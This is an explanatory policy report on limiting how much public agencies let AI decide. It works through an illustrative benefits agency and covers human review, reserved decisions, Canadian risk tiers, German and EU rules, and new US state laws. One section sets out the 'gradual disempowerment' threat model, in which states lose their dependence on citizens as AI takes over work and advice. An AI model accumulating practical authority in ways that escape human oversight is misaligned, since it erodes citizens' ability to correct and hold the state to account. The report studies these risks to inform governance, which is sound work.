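# Limiting the decision authority of AI in public institutions: human review, human office-holding and funding for human skills

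## What it means for AI to hold decision authority, and why governments limit it

Decision authority is the power to settle a matter that affects other people. A caseworker uses it to refuse a housing benefit, and a tax officer uses it to set the value of a house. Public bodies once gave this power only to officials. They have since given some of it to software, first to programs that applied fixed rules and more recently to machine-learning systems and language models. The US federal government listed more than 2,100 uses of AI in a January 2025 inventory, according to Context's news report *Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans*.

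Governments can limit how much AI systems decide. They can require a person to review the AI's output. They can reserve public offices for people and give an outside body control over how those offices use AI. They can also fund the human skills that both measures depend on. Whether a limit works depends on its purpose and on how much authority the AI had to begin with.

A hypothetical benefits agency grants or refuses 100,000 claims a year. It uses an AI system that produces the wrong output for 5% of them, or 5,000 a year. These figures are illustrative.

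### Five degrees of authority

The AI's part in the agency's decisions could be slight or total. Five degrees cover most of the range.

| Degree | What happens to a claim at the agency |
|---|---|
| Inform | The AI finds the relevant rule or document. An official works out the decision. |
| Recommend | The AI proposes to grant or refuse. Nothing happens until an official acts. |
| Decide unless a human objects | The AI's decision takes effect unless an official steps in to stop it. |
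| Decide alone, subject to appeal | The AI grants or refuses. The claimant can ask a human to look again. |
| Decide alone, with no appeal | The AI's answer is final. |

When an AI informs or recommends, a human is "in the loop", meaning that the output takes effect only after a person acts on it. When the AI decides unless someone objects, the human is "on the loop", watching and able to intervene. When the AI decides alone, lawyers call the result a "solely automated decision", meaning that no human was involved in a way that could change it.

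Current practice covers most of this range. MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief* describes AI that only informs, a chatbot that answers policy questions from US Social Security Administration staff with links to the underlying documents. Denmark has gone much further. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) studied four areas of Danish administration. In one, which helps people return to work after long illness, the system gathers data and suggests the next procedural step, and officials handle all of the roughly 120,000 decisions a year. In the other three (illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation), the systems make 70 to 80% of decisions with no official involved, from collecting the data to notifying the person and updating the databases. For illness benefits, with about 40,000 decisions a year, that would be 28,000 to 32,000 decisions.

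In the remaining Danish cases, where data are missing or the law calls for discretion, the system passes the case to an official, suggests what to do, and takes the case back once the official has acted. A single system can therefore hold different degrees of authority in different cases, so a government that wants to limit that authority has to consider each type of decision separately.

How much authority an AI has also depends on which decision is in question. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, for review. Staff decide what happens to the claim, the department told IBTimes UK (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*). The model therefore has little authority over the payment, but it may have a good deal over who gets reviewed. That matters because a review is itself a burden,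 and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews turn up a payment error. The same question arises in the United States, where Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan food-benefit applications for mistakes before payment.

An AI system's decision authority does not depend on how capable it is. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in the running of computer systems, grades authority by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. Choosing its own diagnostic queries makes an AI more capable but gives it no power to change anything. A crude controller with permission to carry out one pre-approved repair has more authority than that AI. Similarly, an agency can buy a better model without giving it more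 authority, or give a great deal of authority to a very simple program.

### Legal and practical authority

Suppose the benefits agency chooses the second degree, in which the AI recommends and an official legally decides. One official signs several hundred recommendations without reviewing them. She is legally responsible for those decisions, but in practice the AI made them, because each claim would have ended the same way without her. If all her colleagues work as she does, the agency's 5,000 wrong outputs (an illustrative figure) become 5,000 wrong decisions signed by officials.

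Legal authority is the right, given by a statute or rule, to make a decision. Practical authority lies with whoever, or whatever, actually determines the outcome. Economists draw much the same distinction between formal and real authority, and *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies it to firms that use AI. Some of its indicators would also be useful for a public agency: whether front-line workers can act on an AI recommendation without sending it to a supervisor, and whether there is a procedure for handling disagreements between the human and the AI. An official with no way to record a disagreement probably has little practical authority.

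In 2016, Arkansas cut the daily help it gave Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, from eight hours to five. The only explanation she received was that a nurse's computer had made the decision. A nurse took part in the process but, by Dobbs's account as reported by Context, did not make the decision. About 4,000 other people had similar trouble. A court later struck down the algorithm, according to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece on automated benefits in The Contrarian.

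Official assurances usually concern legal authority. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that a senior official of the US Department of Veterans Affairs told Congress in 2026 that every disability claim is decided by a trained employee, "not by AI or automation". At the same hearing, a member of Congress argued that the loss of 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, with 600,000 claims pending, makes it harder to keep a human in the loop. The official's statement may well be accurate and does not contradict this concern, because an employee can have the legal authority to decide a claim but, in an understaffed office, lack the time to think about it.

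A careful official will mostly agree with an AI system that is usually right, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that officials have given up their authority. But at the illustrative agency, an official who caught every error would change 5,000 outcomes a year. A record of no changes would be hard to explain unless officials had given up their authority.

Some of the practical authority may lie with the people who set up an AI system, rather than with the AI or the official who reviews its output. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that the human in the loop often appears only after other people have chosen the system's objectives, data and trade-offs. The reviewer sees the output but not those choices. The argument is strong for his main example, a hypothetical city platform that adjusts traffic, power prices and police patrols all at once,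 because no separate decision exists for anyone to review. It applies less fully to a benefits claim, which one person can still read from start to finish. Even then, whoever sets the agency's system to refuse claims when in doubt has decided many of them in advance.

### Wrong decisions, and someone to answer for them

The most familiar reason to limit AI is to protect people from wrong decisions. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated system, MiDAS, falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its fraud flags were wrong, and the state paid $20 million, according to The Contrarian. In Rhode Island, a new system in 2016 wrongly cut off food assistance to 170,000 people, according to the watchdog group TechTonic Justice, cited by Context.

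These systems are older than today's language models, so their error rates are a poor guide to how a current system would do. But the problem of scale remains. While a caseworker who misreads a rule gets only her own cases wrong, a program with the same mistake gets every similar case in the state wrong until somebody notices, which took litigation in Michigan and Arkansas.

Preventing errors is a reason to limit the AI's authority only where the limit reduces errors. If the agency's officials, working without AI, would get more than 5,000 claims wrong, then preventing errors is a reason to give the AI more authority.

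Decision authority also requires answerability, which is a separate matter. Someone must be able to give the reasons for a decision, hear a challenge to it and take the blame if it was wrong. The Contrarian reports that Robert Austin was living in his car in Texas with his young daughter in 2022. The state's automated system refused him food stamps, emergency cash and health cover for the girl, all of which they qualified for. Each time he called, he reached nobody who could explain the refusal or take responsibility for it. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US government has had to give notice and a hearing before it cuts off welfare benefits, so an AI with authority to end them without appeal would be unlawful there. But a claimant whose appeal reaches nobody with the power to change the result is in much the same position as one who has no appeal.

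Under administrative law, a public body cannot pass its responsibility to a software supplier or escape it by pleading that "the computer says no", as Roehl and Crompvoets note in their review of the literature. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws on the American rule that Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide an agency when it delegates power. The paper suggests that any delegation to AI should likewise be specific and limited, with some areas closed to it altogether. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) summarises the legal scholars Calo and Citron's argument that agencies weaken citizens' grounds for accepting their authority if they automate away reasons, hearings and reviewable records.

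Better AI does not weaken this reason. Even if a system made no mistakes, a refused claimant would still be entitled to an explanation, and a human would have to take responsibility for that explanation.

### Gradual disempowerment

Another reason to limit AI's decision authority concerns what keeps a state attentive to its people. It would hold even if AI made no errors and a named official answered for each decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this reason. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the people those institutions depended on.

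Kulveit and colleagues begin by arguing that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. States have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. The need for an educated workforce and a willing army pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights. Even routine tax collection depends mostly on people complying without force, and a dictatorship still needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Elections are the visible way citizens steer the state, but Kulveit and colleagues think the state's dependence on its citizens may matter more. They think people overlook this dependence because they have never seen a state without it.

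The closest parallel to such a state is the rentier state, which relies on revenue from oil or similar sources. It can tax its citizens lightly and buy the loyalty of elites and the army, so it has less need to listen to anyone else.

AI could put many more states in that position. If AI systems do most of the work, tax revenue will come mainly from the profits they generate. Automated surveillance and weapons reduce the number of people whose refusal could stop a government. In the civil service and the courts, AI replaces officials who applied the rules with some discretion.

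Decision authority can pass to AI even if no AI seeks power and every system does exactly what its operators asked. People hand over decisions for ordinary reasons. The software is cheaper and faster than staff, rival states are adopting it, and it does not build up its own power base or object on grounds of conscience. People may go on voting and politicians may go on passing laws, but the politicians turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. The legislature then formally makes the decisions but in practice approves what AI recommends.

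Redistribution would not obviously repair the damage either. Suppose the state taxes AI profits and pays the money out to citizens who no longer earn much. They are better off, but they now depend on a state that has less need of them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the state would then have economic leverage over its people, and a benefits agency is one place it would use that leverage.

The evidence for this chain is uneven. The historical part draws on a substantial literature. The comparison with oil states is looser, since those states differ from others in many ways and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Nobody has measured how far any state's dependence on its citizens has fallen because of AI, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026),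 which examines a similar pathway, adds that dependence on AI need not end in disempowerment. It counts the loss as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. A limit on AI authority can therefore have a definite aim, which is to ensure that there are still people who could take the work back.

Keeping humans in their posts may not be enough to preserve human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output drifts from what people value, human influence shrinks even though humans still hold every post.

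### Which policy serves which reason

Human review mainly protects people from wrong decisions. A reviewer checks individual cases, before or after the decision takes effect, and corrects the wrong ones. This works only to the extent that reviewers catch the errors, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, makes them less likely to do so. Review can also give a claimant like Austin someone to talk to. It does little to keep the state dependent on its people, since an agency could dismiss a thousand caseworkers and keep twenty reviewers.

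The main purpose of human office-holding with outside oversight is answerability. The law reserves certain posts and decisions for humans, so that there is someone to question and, if necessary, dismiss. A body outside the agency controls whether and how the agency uses AI. That body can examine the objectives and thresholds that Santoro worries about, which a reviewer of single cases never sees. The dependence argument also supports this policy, because a state that must fill its offices with people still depends on their willingness to serve, and they can refuse.

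The dependence argument most directly supports public funding for human skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in abilities that AI seems about to replace, which makes the replacement more likely. Some writers fear that governments will do the same, and call this the intelligence curse, by analogy with the oil curse. A legal minimum for education spending would oblige the state to keep funding education even if it no longer needed to. Kulveit and colleagues also list mandatory human oversight and limits on AI autonomy among their remedies, though they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

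Skills also matter for the other two policies. In the illustrative example, an official who could not decide a claim unaided has little chance of telling which 5,000 of the agency's 100,000 outputs are wrong.

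## Choosing which decisions to keep for humans

A reserved decision is one that the law requires a human to make, regardless of what AI can do. Reserving every public decision would mean switching off software that has calculated taxes and pensions for decades, so whoever drafts a limit has to specify which classes of decision it covers.

### Tests for a class of decisions

The obvious test is severity, or how much a person loses if the decision is wrong. Reversibility is a separate test. An agency that wrongly refuses a claimant benefits can pay her the arrears later, but it cannot give back the flat she lost while waiting. Mistakenly using force or taking away someone's liberty causes severe harm that cannot be undone, so a drafter can reserve these decisions for humans without weighing much else.

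For some uses of AI, reserving decisions for humans is not enough. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments should first draw "red lines" around uses that would be unacceptable however accurate the system became. One of his examples is police facial recognition in Detroit, where a false match led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Human officers had investigated the case and made the arrest, so a rule reserving those decisions for humans would have made no difference. Several American jurisdictions have banned police use of the technology.

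The need for discretion is harder to judge. An official has nothing to weigh when a rule pays a fixed sum to everyone over 67, but she must weigh conflicting aims in a case nobody foresaw when she applies a standard such as "exceptional hardship". Green thinks machine learning may suit pure prediction problems, but not decisions that balance a prediction against other factors.

It also matters whether anyone can detect an error afterwards. Anyone can find an arithmetic mistake by redoing the sum. But a defendant jailed before trial never gets the chance to show that he would have come to court, so no record will show that jailing him was a mistake. At the illustrative benefits agency, people the system wrongly refuses may complain, but most of those it wrongly pays will not.

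Green would set the human role according to how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He considers an algorithm trustworthy if rigorous tests on the task itself have shown it to be accurate and fair, and if outsiders can inspect it. He would require more testing when the stakes are higher. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the decision should rest mainly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, humans should decide alone. In the mixed cases, humans should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only where evidence shows that it improves their decisions.

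A better product can quickly make an algorithm more trustworthy, but it does not change how much discretion the law requires. A limit set because of poor accuracy therefore needs a review date, while one set to preserve discretion does not.

### Mechanism and policy

The remaining test is whether a decision sets policy or applies it. Computer scientists make a similar distinction in software design between a mechanism, which is a tool that people can use in many ways, and a policy, which determines the right way to use it. Ford (2020), in *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*, applies this distinction to government. He would let AI measure a car's speed, but not decide whether its driver looks suspicious enough to stop. He would let it identify houses in an aerial photograph, but not even recommend which neighbourhoods should get more police attention.

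Ford gives four reasons. First, people should live under published rules that they can understand and contest, but a trained model is opaque. Second, a model absorbs the biases in its data, including ones nobody thought to check for. Third, it learns only from the past, so it treats past practice as the right guide to the future. Fourth, the people it governs did not choose it and cannot hold it to account. Ford, following the political theorist Robert Dahl, thinks such a guardian will sooner or later stop serving their interests.

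He does not accept a human in the loop as a solution, because the human will tend to approve a recommendation that is usually right and can blame the AI when it is wrong. He also rejects explainable AI as a solution, arguing that many different rule books could fit the same data and that training will find the one that most closely reproduces past mistakes.

A model that estimates how likely each benefit claim is to contain an error, so that the agency can choose which ones to review, is a hard case for Ford's line between policy and mechanism. The estimate resembles a measurement, such as a car's speed, but choosing a claimant for review resembles a single traffic stop, which Ford treats as policy. Suppose instead that parliament passes a rule requiring the agency to review every claim whose declared earnings differ from tax records by more than 10%. Software that compares the two figures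 is plainly mechanism, even if it picks many of the same claims, because humans chose the criterion and a claimant can read it.

Even a single document can call for both mechanical work and judgment. Finding the date of an operation in a doctor's letter is mechanical, but deciding from the same letter whether the claimant is "severely disabled" involves a judgment about what the phrase should cover.

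Taken literally, Ford's position would bar AI from making recommendations in most casework, because he excludes AI from implementing and enforcing policy as well as defining it. A narrower version is easier to put into law. It would require humans to write the criteria, allow AI to check whether a case meets them, and use the other tests to decide what else the AI may do.

### A list of reserved decisions

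The simplest way to turn these tests into law is to list the decisions that only humans may make. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) mentions one such proposal, a 2023 US bill called the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. A list is easy to understand, and officials can tell at once whether it covers a given decision. Its main weakness is that drafters leave out decisions they did not foresee.

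The effect of a list also depends heavily on its wording. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This can be mistaken for a rule that reserves the use of force for humans.

The directive's requirement for "appropriate" human judgment is looser than requiring a human in the loop. With a human in the loop, a person selects each target or group of targets, and the directive calls such weapons semi-autonomous. The directive also covers, but does not ban, autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Senior officials must approve the covered systems before development and again before use, though the Deputy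 Secretary of Defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. People can exercise the required judgment when deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A 2018 US government white paper called "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment that fits every situation.

There may be good military reasons for that flexibility. In a civilian law, the same wording could defeat the purpose of reserving decisions for humans. If a statute required "appropriate human judgment" over benefit refusals, the agency could argue that it complied because a manager approved the software once a year. A drafter who wants a person to decide each claim has to state that requirement explicitly.

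### Risk tiers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal systems by risk into four impact levels. A system's level is determined by its score on a questionnaire, which the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (October 2025 version) describes. The table gives the score band for each level alongside the requirements from the directive's 2023 text.

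| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision |

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at levels III and IV. The October 2025 guidance still uses the four levels and ties the extent of human involvement to them.

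Tiers handle unforeseen cases better than a list does, because every new system gets a score. A checklist on human intervention from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) also supports tiers, advising that oversight be proportionate to the risk, with lighter arrangements for low-risk processing.

The Canadian questionnaire adds up points from all areas of risk, so even the maximum score for impact isn't enough on its own to require a human decision. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points. Questions about the impact of the decision, including its severity and reversibility, account for 52 of those points, and questions about data account for 55. A system with the maximum score for impact and the maximum of 8 for the type of decision would have 60 points. If it scored nothing elsewhere, that would be 36% and Level II, where a human doesn't have to make the decision.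 A real system would score some points in other areas, but it would need about 26 more to reach Level III.

Good safeguards can also lower the level. An agency that earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation may deduct 15% from its risk score. A system with 95 points scores 56%, which is Level III. The deduction brings it down to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II, and a human no longer has to make the decision. Under the guidance, departments that do not know the answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring option, which reduces the measured risk. A drafter who borrows the Canadian model could fix both problems by making some answers decisive whatever the total score, for example by sending every irreversible decision to a human.

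### Automation only where the law leaves no discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, as printed in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, permits a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion here means a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, and a margin of assessment is room to judge whether they are met.

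For example, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, in Bavaria's collection of state law (Gesetze Bayern), lets the regional broadcaster issue broadcasting fee notices automatically, as long as this involves no discretion or margin of assessment.

A German benefits agency would not necessarily fall under this rule. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, notes that tax law and social law have their own provisions, which let the administration choose full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Much then depends on who decides what counts as a reason. If the agency's own software does this, it also determines how far its authority extends.

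The section 35a test is stable, because a more capable model does not create or remove legal discretion. It also requires the legislature to approve automation for each area of law. But it ignores how severe a decision's consequences are. A law that stops all payments to anyone who misses a deadline gives officials no discretion, yet applying it could leave a family without food. The test also gives a government that wants to automate a reason to replace a flexible hardship rule with a formula. And it covers only full automation, so it does not prevent an official from signing whatever the system recommends.

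### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Reserving a decision for humans is only one way to reduce the harm that AI might do. Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through three stages: someone uses an AI system in a risky way, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Avoidance prevents or reduces the risky use. Defence is meant to stop that use from causing the initial harm. Remedy limits the damage when the initial harm still happens.

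Bernardi and colleagues apply the categories of avoidance, defence and remedy to a society that gradually hands its decisions to AI. Avoidance would bar automation from certain government roles until the systems had proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs. Defence includes human-in-the-loop rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Remedy includes shared incident reports and a power to remove a harmful AI decision-maker from its role. They offer these measures as illustrations and do not claim that any of them works.

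To choose between remedy, defence and avoidance, a drafter can consider whether errors can be detected and reversed. Remedy is enough where people notice errors and the agency can undo them. Defence suits more serious decisions, provided that reviewers actually catch errors. Avoidance is the only option where an error would be permanent and nobody could be relied on to catch it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agency's AI proposes to grant 70,000 of the 100,000 claims and refuse 30,000, and that 5% of the proposals in each group are wrong. That makes 3,500 wrong grants and 1,500 wrong refusals. If the agency relies on remedy alone, and 40% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and win, it corrects 600 refusals and leaves 900 people without money they were owed. Hardly anyone will appeal against a wrong grant.

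The agency could treat grants and refusals differently. Oriol Mir's chapter in a book edited by Hofmann and Pflücke (2024) distinguishes automated decisions that favour the person from those that do not. If the law reserved only refusals for officials, they would decide 30,000 claims instead of 100,000, including all 1,500 that the system would wrongly refuse. The system would still wrongly grant 3,500 claims. These would cost public money, and the agency would later demand repayment from some claimants, so it would need to check a sample of grants as well.

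### The case against reserving decisions

Reserving a decision for humans does some harm if they decide worse than AI. The classic evidence that they may is work by Kleinberg and colleagues, including their 2018 study of bail. Green, a critic of these systems, cites this work as evidence that algorithms make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants.

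The argument applies beyond bail. When officials have discretion, two claimants with identical circumstances can get opposite answers because different officials read their files, and some officials are prejudiced or tired. An agency can test a program on 10,000 old cases before using it, which it could never do with a new recruit. If the illustrative agency's officials would get 8% of claims wrong unaided, against 5% for the AI, then reserving every claim for officials would produce 3,000 more wrong decisions a year.

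A general right to a human decision would impose that burden everywhere. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued against such a right in 2020, and Green accepts that it may be inadvisable.

Research on algorithms in use weakens the argument for automation but does not defeat it. Green points to high error rates in systems that governments have used in criminal justice, education, policing and welfare. He also cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms shifts over time, and that people often distrust accurate predictions and rely too much on flawed ones. Comparing an algorithm with a judge therefore does not show how well a judge will decide with the algorithm's help. The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a related difficulty in *State v. Loomis*. According to Green, it approved the use of risk scores in court only if they did not change any decision, which left no reason to use them.

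Reuben Binns, also writing in 2020, argued that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. A legislature could agree with both Binns and Huq by reserving particular classes of decision for humans, since Huq rejects a right that would cover all decisions and Binns defends human judgment for some of them.

They would conflict over a decision that needs contextual judgment and that AI appears to make better than humans do. A current language model can read a claimant's letter and respond to details that no rule mentions. The common reply that algorithms follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to unusual circumstances (Green 2022) is therefore dated.

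A better reply to the claim that AI is "more accurate" is that some decisions have no outcome against which accuracy can be measured. A prediction that a defendant will come to court can be checked, at least if the judge releases the defendant. But whether a widow's debts amount to exceptional hardship depends on how much weight the public wants to give to need, fairness to other claimants and cost, and no later event will show which answer was correct. Even if an AI closely matched the decisions of experienced officials, that would prove only that it could imitate them. The case for automating such decisions therefore has to rest on consistency, speed and cost. The argument for keeping a human is that someone can then defend how these considerations were weighed and answer for the decision.

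### Four tasks at the benefits agency

The tests sort the agency's work as follows. The last column uses the five degrees of authority, from informing an official to deciding alone with no appeal.

| Task | What settles it | Most authority the AI should have |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic of entitlement | The law fixes the formula, and anyone can redo the sum | Decide alone, subject to appeal |
| Fraud accusation | Severe, hard to undo and may lead to prosecution | Inform |
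| Hardship exemption | Conflicting aims and no agreed right answer | Inform, or recommend if trials show that officials then decide better |
| Change to the eligibility rules | Sets policy for every claimant | Inform |

Arithmetic is the easiest part of a decision to automate. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* leaves automated calculations and straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age, outside the directive. Section 35a would also allow full automation here if a legal provision permitted it. But if a claimant disputes a fact that affects the amount, such as whether two people live together as a couple, an official should decide it.

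Humans should decide whether to accuse someone of fraud, because an accusation can take away her income and damage her reputation long before anyone clears her, as Michigan's false accusations showed. The term "fraud detection" can hide how serious this decision is. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) match oversight to risk and suggest a human on the loop for financial fraud detection. That seems right for a bank that blocks a card payment and can unblock it within the hour, but it would be far too little oversight for a public accusation of dishonesty. The agency's AI could still gather mismatched records and show them to an investigator, who would decide whether they justified an accusation.

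Choosing whom to investigate is a lesser decision but still has consequences. The Canadian guide counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision in its own right. If the agency lets a model choose, it should also review a random sample of claims. Otherwise it cannot tell how many errors the model misses or whether the model's choices are better than chance.

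Hardship exemptions require so much discretion that they fall into Green's mixed category even if the AI is excellent. An official should decide them by default. The AI can find relevant documents and earlier cases, but the agency should let it recommend an answer only after a trial has compared officials' decisions with and without its recommendations.

A change to the eligibility rules affects all 100,000 claims, yet the Canadian directive would not cover an AI system that helped draft the change. The directive applies to administrative decisions about particular clients, and the guide only invites departments to comply when a system supports policy decisions. A drafter should cover these systems too, and should define a rule change broadly enough to include changes to the software. If the agency sets its system to require three proofs of rent instead of one, some people will lose their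 benefit although no law has changed. A human with the authority to make policy should have to approve that setting.

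## Writing a rule that requires human review

After a legislature chooses which decisions need a human, it has to specify what that human must do. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by their central principle.

| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20, all of them laws or bills | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
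| Insist that a human keeps discretion | 14, of which 10 concern American risk-scoring tools | Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives supervisors full discretion over which reports of child neglect to investigate, whatever the risk score |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7, mostly guidance | Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that use facial recognition |

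Article 22, as adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include decisions that national law authorises. Argentina, Kenya and South Africa have similar default bans. Brazil and Québec allow solely automated decisions but give people protections against them. Twelve of the laws and bills in this group include a right to have a human look at the decision afterwards.

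The word "solely" creates a loophole. If the illustrative benefits agency lets its AI refuse claims without human review, those refusals are solely automated and the rule applies. Suppose the agency then hires an official to click "confirm" on 400 refusals a day. Read literally, the rule no longer applies, although every claim ends the same way. The rule therefore gives the agency a reason to employ a token reviewer.

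European regulators tried to close the loophole through guidance. In 2018 a group of EU data protection authorities advised that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and in 2020 the UK's Information Commissioner likewise advised that rubber-stamping is not enough. Such guidance helps, but a new law can include the requirement in its text. Green also notes that a human already made the final decision in many of the most controversial public uses of algorithms, such as bail and child welfare. A ban on solely automated decisions had no effect on these uses.

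Requiring that officials have discretion is not enough, because an official who is free to disagree with an AI may still have no duty to read the file. Requiring "meaningful" review is better, but none of the seven documents in Green's third group defined the term precisely. He found three common elements in them: the reviewer can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works, and considers all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm's output.

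Two American states have since written more detailed rules. California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, covers employers who discipline or dismiss workers and applies from 1 July 2027. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). The law binds public employers, including state bodies, cities and school districts, so a Californian benefits agency would have to follow it when dismissing a caseworker, but not when refusing a claimant.

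The other law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers businesses that use automated tools in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, public benefits and other important matters. But according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the state's Department of Law wrote in October that the act does not apply to state and local governments, though it encouraged them to comply voluntarily. Neither law would therefore protect people claiming benefits from a state agency, but both contain wording that a drafter could borrow.

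### The trigger

The trigger is the phrase that determines whether the rule applies to a decision. SB 947 has two triggers. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and an employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must have a human corroborate the decision.

The statute does not define "primarily relies", and litigation over the phrase is likely, according to a guide for employers in the National Law Review (2026). The employer bears some of this uncertainty because, once someone shows that it used an automated system to make the decision, it must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

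Colorado's trigger is broader. SB 26-189 applies when an automated output "materially influences" a decision. To meet that test, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending.

This test is hard to apply when the human and the AI agree. If an official would have refused the claim anyway, the recommendation arguably had no effect on the outcome. Colorado's draft rules of August 2026 addressed this by presuming, in certain circumstances, that the output was a material influence unless the company could show that a human had exercised independent judgment. The draft offered two versions of the test. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the second would make it easier for companies to argue that their tools fell outside the act.

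Speakers at a public hearing on 26 October still disagreed about the presumption. Some wanted the test to depend on how much the company relied on the tool, while others supported the presumption, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Crenshaw wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption should be narrowed to match the statute, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026).

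A rebuttable presumption that a decision was automated helps stop agencies from using a token human reviewer to avoid the rule. If the rule covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, an agency can avoid it by pointing to a signature. The presumption requires the agency to produce evidence that the person who signed exercised some judgment.

The next table shows how the three triggers would apply to ways the agency might refuse a claim if its statute used the same wording.

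| How the agency refuses a claim | "Solely" | "Primarily relies" | "Materially influences" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI refuses and nobody looks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An official signs the AI's recommendation without opening the file | Not covered, read literally | Covered | Covered |
| An official reads the file and gives the AI's score some weight | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if the score affects the outcome |
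| The AI only summarises the file, and an official decides from the summary | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

The gap in the last row is serious now that language models can summarise a long file in seconds. Colorado exempts tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. But if a summary leaves out the one hospital letter that explains why a claimant missed her appointment, the official will refuse the claim, and the AI will in practice have decided it.

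Colorado also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. A benefits agency that copied this exclusion would remove protection from people it suspects of fraud, who have the most to lose from an error.

A broad trigger creates a lot of review work, because the illustrative agency's AI makes a recommendation on every claim. Colorado limits this work by giving a right to review only after an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal or a reduction. At the agency, only the 30,000 proposed refusals would then be open to review.

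### Before or after, and who has to ask

SB 947 requires a human to check the system's output before the employer uses it to discipline or dismiss a worker, even if the worker doesn't ask for the check. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for either purpose. In Colorado, the review comes after the decision, and only if the person asks for it.

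Green objects to reviewing decisions after they take effect because this leaves the person harmed by a wrong decision to get it corrected. That person has already lost the benefit or the job and may not know that they can ask for a review, and the review may be slow. At the illustrative agency, appeals would leave 900 of the 1,500 wrong refusals uncorrected.

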